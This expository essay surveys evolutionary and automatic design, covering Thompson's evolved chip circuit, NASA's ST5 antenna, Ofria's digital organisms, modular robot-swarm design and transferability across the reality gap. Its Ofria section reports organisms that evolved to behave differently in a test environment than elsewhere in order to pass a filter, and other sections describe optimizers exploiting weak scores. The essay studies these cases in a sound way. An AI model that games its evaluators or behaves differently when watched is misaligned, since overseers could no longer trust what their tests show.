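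Digital designers treat every cell as either on or off. This works if the cells have time to settle, so designers usually let feedback loops update only when a clock ticks. Thompson allowed feedback of any kind and provided no clock or outside components for timing. The circuit had 100 cells that each responded within a few nanoseconds, and it had to distinguish signals whose cycles lasted about 100,000 times longer, which many people thought was impossible.

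The chip's one remaining safeguard was that its internal connections carry signals in only one direction, so no configuration could damage it. The search could therefore try any setting of the 1,800 bits that defined a circuit without first checking whether it was safe.

The scoring needed more work than the design space. Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each signal in random order, and its score depended on the difference between its average output voltages for the two. An earlier version checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and evolution failed because small improvements earned nothing. With the averaged score, a circuit that just connected its input to its output could earn points, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Evolution could not get past these useless circuits until Thompson adjusted the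 weights of the two measurements so that such circuits scored zero. The final weights differ by only 0.7 percent. Banning direct connections would also have solved the problem, but it might have blocked a useful path, since the best circuits were still largely copying the input to the output after 220 generations.

After about 4,100 generations the circuit worked without visible errors. Thompson found that only 32 of the 100 cells mattered by holding constant the outputs of as many cells as he could without affecting the result. Some of the 32 had no connecting path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when their outputs were held constant. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Thompson thought a human designer would have needed much more silicon, but conceded that a "genius" might prove this wrong.

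The circuit's timing depended on physical properties that change with heat. During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. Outside it, the circuit became unreliable but did not stop working altogether. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10-kilohertz signal sometimes dropped to zero. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for the 1-kilohertz signal sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

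The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon it evolved on. When Thompson loaded the best circuit into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new location, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. At five seconds per test and 50 circuits per generation, that would have taken about seven hours. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model, and it did not work when researchers simulated it or rebuilt it from separate components.

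Newer chips have the same problem. Whitley and colleagues loaded a hand-designed oscillator into four chips of the same model and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, a spread of about 6 percent. They then copied their evolved oscillator to three chips on which it had not evolved. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at an entirely different frequency on the third. Three chips are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result shows that an evolved circuit can transfer much worse than a simple conventional one.

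Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, had already warned that freedom from conventional design rules "comes at some cost". Those rules make circuits larger, but they also allow one design to work on millions of slightly different chips. Thompson scored circuits on one part of one chip in one room, so a circuit that worked only there could still get the maximum score.

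### Evolving circuits that work on more than one chip

Thompson chose to broaden the test rather than restore the design rules. He planned to evaluate every circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run at the same time, so the tests would take no longer than before. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would do badly on the others, but the search could still use any property the chips shared.

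Whitley and colleagues describe the "Evolvatron", which Thompson built to expose circuits to a range of controlled conditions while they evolved. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, present a strategy for evolving robust circuits and argue that conventional methods never consider most of the possible designs, some of which may be better. Thompson and Layzell (2000) then made robustness their main subject in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*.

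Testing a circuit on ten chips can expose strong dependence on one piece of silicon but may miss weaker dependence. If a circuit fails on a fraction p of all chips, it passes on ten randomly chosen ones with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. A circuit that fails on 30 percent of chips passes about 3 percent of the time, but one that fails on 10 percent passes about 35 percent of the time. Because the search tries many circuits and keeps those that pass, a faulty circuit is more likely to get through by luck. Thompson recognized that the plan might not succeed, because no test can include every combination of conditions.

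How the designer combines the ten results also matters. If the score is their average, a circuit that works perfectly on nine chips and fails on the tenth scores 90 percent. If only the worst result counts, it scores zero, which is closer to what a manufacturer wants. But almost every early circuit would also score zero, and the search could no longer build on the small improvements that Thompson's experiment depended on. A designer could start with the average and give the worst result more weight later.

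### NASA's ST5 antenna

Evolved designs are not always so strange. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Lohn, a researcher in evolutionary design, observes that several algorithms had produced designs other inventors had already patented. Lohn also worked with Gregory Hornby and others at NASA on an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three small satellites launched in 2006. Their antenna looks like a bent paper clip, but it worked in space as well as in the simulator.

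The antenna had to fit inside a cylinder 15.24 centimetres (six inches) high and wide, and weigh no more than 165 grams. In the version with branching arms, the team also required four identical arms spaced evenly around the centre, so the search designed one arm and copied it. Within these limits, the wires could bend and branch in ways that few engineers would have tried.

The score measured the antenna's performance in an electromagnetic simulator. One part was the voltage standing wave ratio, which shows how much of the signal the antenna reflects instead of transmitting. The ratio had to be below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency (less than 1 percent of the power reflected) and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency (less than 4 percent). The other part was signal strength in the required directions, between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical.

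The size limit was harder to get around than the lock on Ecarlat's gripper because it applied directly to what NASA cared about, which was whether the antenna fit inside the cylinder. No movement could change that. The evolutionary search also had less opportunity to exploit the antenna's surroundings than it did with Thompson's circuit. An antenna's performance depends mainly on the shape of its wires, which manufacturers can reproduce, and engineers understand the relevant physics well.

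NASA later changed the satellites' orbit, so the antenna also had to cover directions closer to the vertical. The team kept the size limit, since the space for the antenna had not changed, but revised the score and ran the search again. They had a new design within about a month. The search could handle the new requirement because the limits did not prescribe a particular shape.

### Ofria's digital organisms

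Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, self-copying programs that evolve without an explicit score. An organism that performs certain tasks runs its code faster and so multiplies faster. Ofria wanted to know how organisms evolve to withstand frequent mutations. He tried to exclude the effect of faster copying by removing every mutation that increased an organism's copying speed.

Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the new organism in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to pass the test by not copying when they received those inputs, while copying themselves quickly everywhere else.

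Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but copying speeds continued to rise because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, depending on the inputs. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing. The system tested only mutants, so after an organism passed, its unmutated descendants weren't tested, and about half of them could still benefit from the task.

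Repeating the test would have reduced the problem without solving it. An organism that performs a task with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests by never performing the task in them. If p is one half and n is ten, about one organism in a thousand still passes. Evolution produces many mutants, and a single successful one can have many descendants. An organism that performs the task only 10 percent of the time gains less from it but passes all ten tests about 35 percent of the time.

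Measuring organisms where they lived finally solved the problem. Ofria tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and immediately deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer be slow during the test and fast afterwards, because the system now measured the same behaviour that gave it an advantage. The comparison with ancestors would also have prevented small gains from accumulating. If each generation could copy itself 1 percent faster than its parent without being detected, copying would be 2.7 times as fast after 100 generations.

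Ofria kept the same aim and the same penalty, deletion, and improved only the measurement that enforced the limit. The original filter failed because it measured behaviour in artificial conditions and at a single moment. Unless a system makes forbidden candidates impossible to build, a hard limit needs an evaluator just as a score does, and an optimizer can exploit a weak evaluator.

### A minimum height for a humanoid

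Simulated humanoids often have a minimum-height rule. In one widely used version of the task, a run ends when the centre of the torso drops below one metre, so a humanoid that has fallen over cannot keep collecting points. The rule is easy to enforce because the simulator computes the exact height. But it also excludes crawling and very low crouches, even if the humanoid could move quickly that way.

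Batra reportedly found a new gait by lifting such a rule. Whether a low gait counts as a success depends on the humanoid's purpose, as it did for Ha's two-legged game character. If a researcher only wants the body to cross the ground quickly, the rule may exclude a good solution. The score may record only distance or speed, so it isn't enough to decide whether a low gait is acceptable. In a simulator, a designer can run the search once without the rule and see what gaits appear.

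## Robot swarms built from a small set of behaviours

Most of the designers described so far changed something after an exploit and checked whether the next run looked better. Few compared a restricted search with a freer one under the same conditions, as researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles have done repeatedly since 2014 with groups of small wheeled robots. The researchers gave two kinds of design method the same simulator, missions, scores and number of simulation runs. The methods differ mainly in the programs they can produce.

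A robot swarm works without a leader or a central computer. Every robot runs the same program and reacts to what it senses nearby. The designer knows what the whole group should do, such as gather in one place, but has to write rules for a single robot. Nobody has a general method for deriving those rules from the desired group behaviour. An optimizer doesn't need one, because it can try many programs in a simulator and score how the whole group behaves.

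Most of the experiments used the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot 7 centimetres in diameter. It can sense nearby obstacles, light, the colour of the floor (black, grey or white) and other e-pucks up to 70 centimetres away. Its program reads these sensors and sets the speed of each wheel ten times a second.

### Modules and neural networks

The freer method, EvoStick, evolves a neural network that connects the sensors directly to the two wheels through 50 adjustable weights. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a typical setup for evolving robots. EvoStick starts with 100 random networks and tests each one ten times in simulation. The best 20 pass unchanged into the next generation, and mutated copies of them fill the other 80 places.

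The restricted methods belong to a family named AutoMoDe, short for automatic modular design. The first, Vanilla, builds a finite-state machine, a program that is in one of a few states at a time and moves between them when certain conditions hold. In each state the robot performs one of six ready-made behaviours: explore, stop, approach a light, avoid a light, approach other robots, or avoid other robots. Bozhinoski and Birattari (2022) explain in *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms* that an exploring robot drives straight ahead until it meets an obstacle, then turns on the spot for a random time. Of the six kinds of transition between states, three depend on the colour of the floor, two depend on the number of nearby robots, and one happens at random with a fixed probability. A machine can have at most four states, with at most four transitions out of each.

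Francesca and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the robot approaches its neighbours until it reaches black floor, where it switches to the second state and stands still. At each step in the second state, it has a 25 percent chance of switching back to the first, and it always switches back if the floor is grey. On black floor, the robot therefore stands still for four steps on average, then moves for one. It spends about 80 percent of its time there at rest, so robots tend to collect on the black patch.

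The optimizer chooses the behaviours, the connections between them and numerical settings such as the 25 percent. This design space limits the kinds of movement the robots can make, although it still contains more than 10¹⁶ ways to wire a four-state machine. An EvoStick network can make the wheel speeds depend on any weighted mix of sensor readings, whereas Vanilla can only tune six responses and switch between them.

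However, the narrower space allows some control strategies that the wider one does not. EvoStick's network has no memory, so its output depends only on the robot's current sensor readings. A finite-state machine can respond differently to the same readings, depending on its current state.

### The bias-variance argument

A statistical model that can fit almost any pattern will also fit the accidents of its training data, and then it predicts new data badly. This is overfitting. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

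expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the model's predictions over many training samples, like the error of a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training sample to the next. A simpler model usually has more bias and less variance, and it predicts better if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

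Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *AutoMoDe*, applied this idea to robots, with the simulator in place of the training data and the physical world in place of the new data. They suspected that neural networks can express so many behaviours that evolution tunes them to details found only in the simulator. Using ready-made modules instead would add bias, because it would rule out some good behaviours, but it would reduce variance.

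In a simple model of how this could work, a program's simulated score is its real score plus an error. The search keeps the program with the highest simulated score, so it favours programs whose errors raise their scores. If all the programs are equally good in reality and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest-scoring of 1,000 programs has an error of about 3.2σ, and the highest-scoring of 100,000 about 4.4σ. Vanilla and EvoStick had the same number of simulation runs, so in this model the modules would help mainly by reducing σ, because they would leave only programs whose simulated scores are wrong by similar amounts.

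Vanilla did better than EvoStick in the first comparison, which tested gathering in one place and foraging. But the two methods also used different search algorithms. Vanilla used F-Race, which draws candidates at random, tests them on one case after another, and drops any that do significantly worse than another candidate. Francesca and colleagues therefore also trained EvoStick's network with F-Race. This combination was about as good as EvoStick at gathering and worse at foraging, so Vanilla's better results were not simply due to F-Race being the stronger algorithm.

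### Human designers with and without the modules

*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) tested whether Vanilla worked on tasks its inventors had not chosen. Five swarm researchers each invented a task without knowing which modules Vanilla used. Each then programmed a second task freely and a third using only Vanilla's modules and keeping to its limits on states and transitions. They had four hours per task and could test their programs in the simulator but not on robots. Vanilla and EvoStick each had 200,000 simulation runs per task, which took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on 400 processor cores.

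The team then ran every program ten times on 20 real e-pucks:

| Task | What the score measured | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Robots inside a three-walled shelter throughout the run | Vanilla and the humans using modules did best |
| Network | Area covered by the largest connected group at the end | EvoStick and the humans using modules did best |
| Coverage | How well the robots covered the arena outside three forbidden patches | All four methods finished within a few centimetres of each other |
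| Square and circle | How well the robots covered a white square and the edge of a black circle | EvoStick failed completely in four of ten runs, and the others did about equally well |
| Black patch | Robots on a black circle throughout the run | Vanilla was slightly ahead of both groups of humans and significantly ahead of EvoStick |

Across the five tasks, the humans using modules ranked first, although the team had expected the modules to limit their creativity. Vanilla ranked second, and EvoStick and the humans who programmed freely were significantly behind the top two. The free programs scored well in simulation but did badly on the robots, so overfitting does not seem to require a neural network or an evolutionary algorithm. A person can also overfit a program to a simulator by adjusting it until it works there.

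The result for human designers is suggestive but weak. Each task had only one free program and one modular program, written by different people, so the ten runs measure how reliably those programs worked, not how well other designers would have done. Everyone programmed freely on the first day and used the modules on the second, so practice may have helped the modular programs. All five designers also worked in the laboratory that invented AutoMoDe. With access to the robots, they might have found and fixed many of the problems in their free programs.

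Vanilla's search was evidently missing good combinations, since humans had beaten it with the same modules. In their 2015 study, Francesca and colleagues replaced F-Race with Iterated F-Race, which repeats the race several times and draws new candidates close to the survivors of the last one. They named the new method Chocolate. On the same five tasks, it ranked significantly above both Vanilla and the humans using modules. They left out EvoStick and the free programs because both had already done worse, so Chocolate's advantage over those two is inferred from the earlier results. The two sets of tests included 350 runs in total.

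The second set of tests also showed that modules do not guarantee a stable result. The team reused the Vanilla programs from the first set, but by then the robots had worn, their firmware was newer, and the arena had been taken apart and reassembled. In the shelter task, the Vanilla program's performance was satisfactorily close to its simulated performance in the first set of tests but differed significantly from it in the second.

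### Nine neural methods and a random walk

EvoStick is a basic method, so a better neural method might have matched the modules. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested nine neural methods in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. Besides EvoStick, they tested two advanced evolutionary algorithms, CMA-ES and xNES, each with two sizes of network, and four versions of NEAT, which evolves a network's connections as well as its weights. For comparison, they included Chocolate and an unoptimized random walk, in which robots drive straight ahead and turn by a random amount when they meet an obstacle.

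The 20 robots had five missions:

- **Aggregation:** choose one of two black areas and gather there. At each moment, every robot in the more popular area earned a point.
- **Homing:** reach a black area. Only robots there at the end of two minutes counted.
- **Foraging:** make as many round trips as possible between food sources and a nest.
- **Shelter:** gather in a shelter with one open side. Every robot inside earned a point at each moment.
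- **Directional gate:** pass through a gate from north to south. The score was the number of correct passages minus the number in the wrong direction.

Each design method produced ten programs for each mission, for a total of 450 neural networks and 50 finite-state machines. Every program had its own budget of 200,000 simulation runs. This experimental design is stronger than that of the earlier studies because it shows how much results vary between programs from the same method. All methods used noise in the simulator and random starting positions, which are standard ways to reduce the reality gap.

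In simulation, the neural methods generally did about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better, and every design method did significantly better than the random walk. On real robots, the neural methods' scores fell sharply, to significantly below Chocolate's and only marginally above the random walk's. Chocolate's scores fell less, and its robots moved in much the same way as in simulation.

The small differences between the neural methods in simulation disappeared on the robots, where CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT had no practical advantage over EvoStick. Chocolate, however, had gained from a stronger search algorithm, and the gain had carried over to real robots. A more powerful optimizer is useful only if raising the score in simulation also improves performance on real robots, as it apparently did with the modules.

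Videos of the robots suggested what had gone wrong. In the simulator, robots slid along walls and past each other, but real ones got stuck and formed clusters, mostly against the walls. Simulated robots also followed neat circular paths together, but some of the real e-pucks' paths were squashed and irregular because the robots differ slightly in their sensors and motors. Both problems got worse as the robots crowded together.

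The missions were specified correctly, since an overhead camera measured the same scores on the real robots and a high score there meant success. The fault was in the simulator, as it was when Sims's swimming creatures drew energy from errors in the simulated physics. Sims fixed his simulator, whereas Chocolate's modules reduced the effect of the simulator's errors without any correction to the simulator or the score.

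### Testing programs in a second simulator

People usually attribute the reality gap to the physical world being more complex than any simulator. Ligot and Birattari (2019), in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, tested this explanation without robots. They designed programs in one simulation model and tested them in another, which they called a pseudo-reality. A pseudo-reality can be very similar to the original model. In *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, for example, it differs in its noise settings, including sensor and wheel noise and the chance that a message between robots gets lost.

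The programs did worse in the second model, even when it was no more complex than the first. In the foraging mission, EvoStick's drop was far too large to be due to chance. Ligot and Birattari had chosen the second model by trial and error to reproduce the pattern seen on real robots, so this experiment showed only that such a drop was possible. They then tested programs in many models sampled at random around the original and found the same pattern.

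These results support the overfitting account. A program can lose much of its score when conditions merely change, and EvoStick's programs are more sensitive to the change than Chocolate's. But the results do not show that overfitting to noise explains the whole loss on real robots. Errors in simulating the physical world may also contribute, such as the faulty friction in the simulator that Hasselmann and colleagues used.

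A larger test suggests how much a pseudo-reality can capture. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 programs for 45 missions from seven earlier studies, together with their scores on real robots. They measured the error of each prediction as

error = ((predicted score − real score) / real score)²

Predictions made with the simulator used for the design had a median error of almost 26 for neural networks, 0.1 for modular programs and 0.08 for programs written by people. These errors are squared, so the typical prediction was off by about five times the real score for a neural network and about a third of it for a modular program. Using the pseudo-reality from the 2019 experiments instead reduced the median error for neural networks to 1, so the typical prediction was still off by as much as the real score. The change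 made little difference for the other two groups.

A pseudo-reality was much less useful for choosing between programs. Ligot and Birattari compared 43,520 pairs of programs. The program that scored higher in the original simulator also did better on real robots in 47 percent of pairs, compared with 54 percent for the pseudo-reality and about 50 percent expected by chance. A designer could use a second simulator to spot programs with badly inflated scores, but would still need robots to find the best one. Other researchers have included in the score how well a program is expected to transfer to real robots.

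### How much the restriction explains

Hasselmann and colleagues attribute Chocolate's success to its relatively small design space, but the kind of behaviour its modules exclude may matter more than the amount. Every Chocolate behaviour except stopping includes obstacle avoidance, so its robots probably spend less time pressed against walls and each other, where the simulator was least accurate. Hasselmann and colleagues take the random walk's stable score as a sign that the simulator was reasonably faithful. But the random walk also turns away from obstacles, so its score is little evidence of how well the simulator handled contact.

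The nine neural methods also provide a rough test of whether larger networks overfit more. The CMA-ES and xNES networks with a hidden layer had 353 weights, about seven times as many as those without one, but the study found no lasting differences between the neural methods on the robots. The test is not decisive, because all nine methods performed close to the random walk, which left little room for the larger networks to do worse.

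Another objection is that experts wrote the modules, so Chocolate starts with working rules for approaching a light or avoiding a wall, while a neural network has to discover them. If this head start fully explained the result, Chocolate should also have been clearly ahead in simulation, and it was not. The head start could still matter if the experts chose rules they knew would work on real e-pucks. Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari (2023) have since developed a modular method that takes its behaviours from a collection generated by novelty search, which rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones.

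The modules also limit what a swarm can do. Hasselmann and colleagues describe their missions as typical of the field but concede that researchers have tackled more complex ones when tailoring the design process to a single mission. Chocolate's robots cannot exchange messages with any content, so no setting of its modules can solve a mission that requires them to. *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots endowed with local communication* describes an extended method for robots that can communicate. Someone has to extend the method again for each new ability, whereas a neural network needs only extra inputs and outputs.

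A poor result can also come from an inadequate search, even when the design space is large enough. In the network task, EvoStick beat Vanilla on real robots. But humans using the same modules as Vanilla did well, and Chocolate later matched them, so the modules could express a good solution that Vanilla's search had missed.

None of these studies tried to help the neural methods by refining the objective, and the group's own rules discourage doing so. Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019) argue in *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* that an automatic method should handle a whole class of missions without human adjustments for any one of them. This rules out watching the resulting swarm and then adding terms to the score. They imagine a gardener whose computers design a new swarm program during the drive to each customer, which leaves no time for corrections. Restricting the design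 space suits this situation because the modules need writing only once, whereas each new mission could need its own repair to the score. For a single important mission, Birattari and colleagues recommend manual or partly automatic design.

The experiments therefore show that these modules transferred better than neural networks optimized for the same scores, but not how they would have compared with neural networks optimized for better-designed scores. The evidence also comes mostly from one laboratory, and Mauro Birattari, who helped invent AutoMoDe, co-wrote all the main comparisons. Independent replications would make the evidence considerably stronger.

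### Other robots and newer methods

Later work from the same group shows that the size of the gap also depends on the robot. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023), Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues applied Chocolate and EvoStick to the Mercator, a robot about three times the size of an e-puck. They produced 120 programs for three missions and tested them with groups of three robots. In simulation, e-pucks did better than Mercators with both methods. In tests on real robots, e-pucks still did better with Chocolate, but Mercators did better with EvoStick, even though its inventors had designed it for e-pucks.

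EvoStick's programs still did not typically reproduce their simulated behaviour on either robot, so the result does not overturn the earlier findings. Chocolate's programs also transferred better than EvoStick's from one kind of robot to the other. But most of the evidence comes from e-pucks, and a large loss on e-pucks does not mean an equally large loss on other robots.

The modules may offer no advantage when robots are tested only in simulation. In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) had five "shepherd" robots gather, scatter or steer ten "sheep" robots. The sheep reacted to coloured lights, but the design methods had to discover how. Across nine scenarios, a modular method and a neural one did about equally well, and both beat human designers who used the same modules. The humans mostly pushed the sheep around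 by moving close to them and seldom used the lights. The earlier advantage of humans confined to modules over unconfined ones therefore does not show that people search a restricted space especially well. The study did not test real robots, so it could not show whether the neural shepherds would have performed worse outside the simulator.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey of robotics as a whole, still treats the reality gap as an important problem for future research. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* gives two reasons why more accurate simulators, the obvious alternative to restricting the programs, are unlikely to be enough: a simulation can never be identical to the real system, and detailed simulations of thousands of robots would need more computing power than researchers can reasonably obtain. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm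 Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) describes a less demanding compromise, in which researchers measure real robots, put the measurements into a lightweight simulator and correct the simulator after further tests.

Other recent work changes where the programs or the scores come from. *GenSwarm* (2025) uses language models to write the robots' control code. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) replaces the hand-written score with examples of the desired behaviour. This kind of learning trains a classifier to distinguish the swarm's behaviour from the examples, and rewards the robots' policy when the classifier fails.

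The resulting policies ran on real TurtleBot 4 robots and produced recognizable behaviour in each mission, except for one policy that made the robots gather when it should have spread them out. The reality gap affected the scores unevenly, and in one mission the robots did better in reality than in simulation. The researchers did not test foraging, a harder mission, on the real robots, partly because the robots lacked a floor sensor and partly because the policies had not done especially well at it in simulation.

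## Scoring robots on how well they transfer from simulation

The modules that made robot swarms more reliable also excluded every behaviour that nobody had written a module for. A designer can instead leave the design space open and change the score, so that the search favours simulated results likely to hold on a real robot. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux did this in their transferability approach. The best argument for it comes from their measurements of thousands of gaits on the same walking robot, both in a simulator and in reality.

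### Thousands of gaits in simulation and reality

The robot had four legs with two motors each. Every motor swung back and forth once per second, and two numbers between 0 and 1 defined the whole gait:

motor angle = 75° × (±p₁ − p₂ sin(2πt − φ))

Here p₁ sets the angle around which the motors swing, p₂ sets how far they swing, and t is time in seconds. The sign of p₁ differs between the two diagonal pairs of legs, and φ puts the lower motor of each leg a quarter of a cycle behind the upper one. The objective was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

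In *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), Mouret, Koos and Doncieux first evolved gaits only in simulation. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but only 411 on the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, so some gaits transferred far better than others. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly, and small errors had large effects on fast gaits in which the robot was often off balance.

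Each gait was defined by only two numbers, so the team could map the entire design space. They ran 5,500 trials in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot, which walked for about 15 hours in total, and interpolated between them. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. In one corner of the map, gaits scored well in simulation but very badly in reality. Many other gaits looked much the same in both and covered more than 900 millimetres in each, about as far as hand-tuned gaits.

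The design space therefore already contained good gaits that transferred. The search missed them because its objective did not reward transfer and other gaits scored higher in the simulator. A limit on p₁ and p₂ that excluded the bad corner would also have helped, but the team knew where that corner was only because they had mapped it. Nobody could make such a map for a controller like EvoStick's, which has 50 weights. Trying just two values of each weight in every combination would take about 10¹⁵ trials.

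### Learning where the simulator is wrong

The transferability approach starts with a measure of disparity, meaning the difference between what a gait does in the simulator and what it does on the robot. For the main experiment, the team compared the two paths of the robot's centre and added up the squared distances between them:

D(x) = Σ |p_sim(t) − p_real(t)|²

where p_sim(t) and p_real(t) are the simulated and real positions at time t. If D is zero, the simulator predicted the path exactly. A gait's transferability is higher when D is lower.

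Each measurement of D requires a real trial, so the algorithm has to estimate D for nearly all gaits. It uses a surrogate model, a quick calculation that stands in for the trial. The surrogate uses a simulated run to record how far the robot went, the average height of its centre and the direction it faced at the end. Its prediction is a weighted average of the disparities of the gaits that the robot has already tried, with more weight on those that behaved more like the new one. For example, suppose the weights are inversely proportional to the square of the difference in behaviour, and the robot has tried two gaits, with disparities of 0.1 and 0.9. If a new gait is three times as different from the second as from the first, the weights are 1 and 1/9, and the predicted disparity is 0.18.

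Learning to predict the real distance directly is hard, because a formula that did this well would have to contain the mechanics of a jointed body. It could hardly learn them from ten trials, and the simulator already contains most of them. Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting where the simulator fails can be much easier. For example, simulated robots often bounce unrealistically when they hit the ground, so a simple rule about height can reject many bad gaits.

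The search then maximizes simulated distance and predicted transferability as two separate objectives. Maximizing transferability alone would reward a robot for standing still, which is easy to simulate perfectly. Suppose gait A covers 1,300 millimetres with a disparity of 8, gait B covers 1,000 with a disparity of 1, and gait C covers 900 with a disparity of 2. The algorithm ranks C below B, which travels farther with less disparity, but it treats A and B as equally good compromises. The designer can look at these compromises before deciding how much disparity matters, whereas a penalty requires that decision before the search.

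The team evolved a population of 40 gaits for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the robot tried the gait that differed most from the others, and the algorithm updated the surrogate. About 10 real trials guided a search through roughly 8,000 simulated gaits. As the population moved towards high scores, the trials increasingly tested the kinds of gait that the search was likely to choose.

The team finally chose the gait that covered the most distance in simulation among those above a minimum predicted transferability. This minimum is a hard limit, but unlike AutoMoDe's modules, it applies to predicted behaviour, and measurements on the robot determine which gaits it excludes.

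### Results from about ten real trials

The team compared the method with four alternatives and ran each at least ten times:

| Method | Trials on the robot | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | None during the search | 411 millimetres on average |
| Simulation, then small adjustments on the robot | 10 steps | Significantly better than simulation only, but much worse than the transferability approach |
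| Evolution on the robot | 20 | Worse than the transferability approach |
| Surrogate model of the distance itself | About 10 | Better than simulation only, but not significantly better than evolution on the robot |
| Transferability approach | About 10 | Best |

*20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) reports that simulated and real distances differed by less than 10 percent for good gaits evolved with the transferability approach, but by more than 100 percent for the best gaits from simulation alone. Results were similar in a second experiment, where a robot had to choose the correct turn in a T-shaped maze.

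The quadruped was an easy test, with only two parameters and many good gaits, but the method still did not find the best one. Gaits of about 1,500 millimetres existed in simulation and in reality, but the best real gaits were probably finely tuned ones that the simulator predicted badly. In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) raise the general objection that a search that rewards accurate simulation may favour simple behaviours and miss those that depend on complicated dynamics. An open design space is less useful if the score discourages the search from exploring much of it.

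The surrogate can also be wrong. Its prediction is a weighted average, which always lies between the lowest and highest disparities measured so far, so it cannot predict that a new gait will transfer worse than every gait tested. For a gait unlike any the robot has tried, it predicts something close to the overall average and doesn't flag the estimate as unreliable. The search can exploit these errors, and many are possible with only ten trials.

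The choice of disparity measure also matters. If it compares only distances, a gait that moves the robot a metre forward in simulation but a metre sideways in reality has a disparity of zero. Comparing paths catches this error, but it also penalizes gaits that are good enough when only distance matters. For example, a gait that veers off by 10 degrees puts the robot about 17 centimetres from its predicted position after a metre.

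Making the simulator more accurate would avoid these problems, but Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis found no notable gain in accuracy from any simulator they tried. They suggest that simulators should instead output a confidence estimate with each score. A simulator could run each candidate many times with slightly different settings, such as friction, and treat a large spread in the results as a sign that the score is unreliable. This needs no real trials, but it can reveal only errors in features that the simulator includes. If the simulator leaves out air resistance, varying the friction won't reveal that a gait works only without air resistance.

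### Evolving on the real robot

Nygaard's team evolved the gait and leg lengths of a four-legged robot on the physical machine instead of in a simulator. The robot could lengthen its own legs with small motors, and the team scored it on speed and stability. Each experiment took 192 trials of up to a minute, or at most 3.2 hours of walking.

Real trials also let the search respond to the robot's actual condition. Reducing the supply voltage from 14.8 to 12 volts cut the joints' speed and torque by about 20 percent, and robots evolved at the higher voltage became up to 38 percent slower. A new search at the lower voltage found different legs and gaits that performed about as well as the originals at low and moderate speeds.

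Even with an evaluator that had no reality gap, the team had to restrict the design space, because each trial was slow and a bad candidate could break something. The search adjusted ten numbers in a ready-made crawling gait. The team used a lower-level controller only in simulation, because finding a stable gait with it took too many trials. They also capped the product of step length and step frequency at 10 metres per minute, since a robot that tried to go faster might damage itself.

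### Noise that hides the simulator's errors

In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tested a remedy that needs much less time on the robot. They evolved neural networks for a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, to avoid obstacles and seek light, and added different amounts of noise to the simulator. The networks behaved most similarly in simulation and reality when the noise was realistic. Without noise, evolution can tune a network to exact sensor readings that never recur. With too much noise, it can produce a network that relies on it, for instance to shake the robot out of a corner.

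Jakobi's "minimal simulations" of 1997 took the idea further. The designer lists the few features of the world that the desired behaviour should depend on and models them reasonably well, with small random variations to allow for measurement error. Everything else in the simulation varies widely from one trial to the next, so a controller that relies on it cannot score well consistently. In the T-maze task, a robot passes a lamp in a corridor and must turn towards the lamp's side at the junction. This behaviour depends on which side the lamp was on and where the walls are, but not on exactly how a corner reflects light, so the designer can make the reflections unpredictable.

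Suppose an ordinary gait covers 1 metre with or without friction, while a gait that exploits frictionless ground covers 3 metres there and none elsewhere. In a simulator that always omits friction, the exploit scores higher. If friction is missing in a quarter of trials, the exploit averages 0.75 metres and scores lower. The exploit has the higher average only when friction is missing in more than a third of trials.

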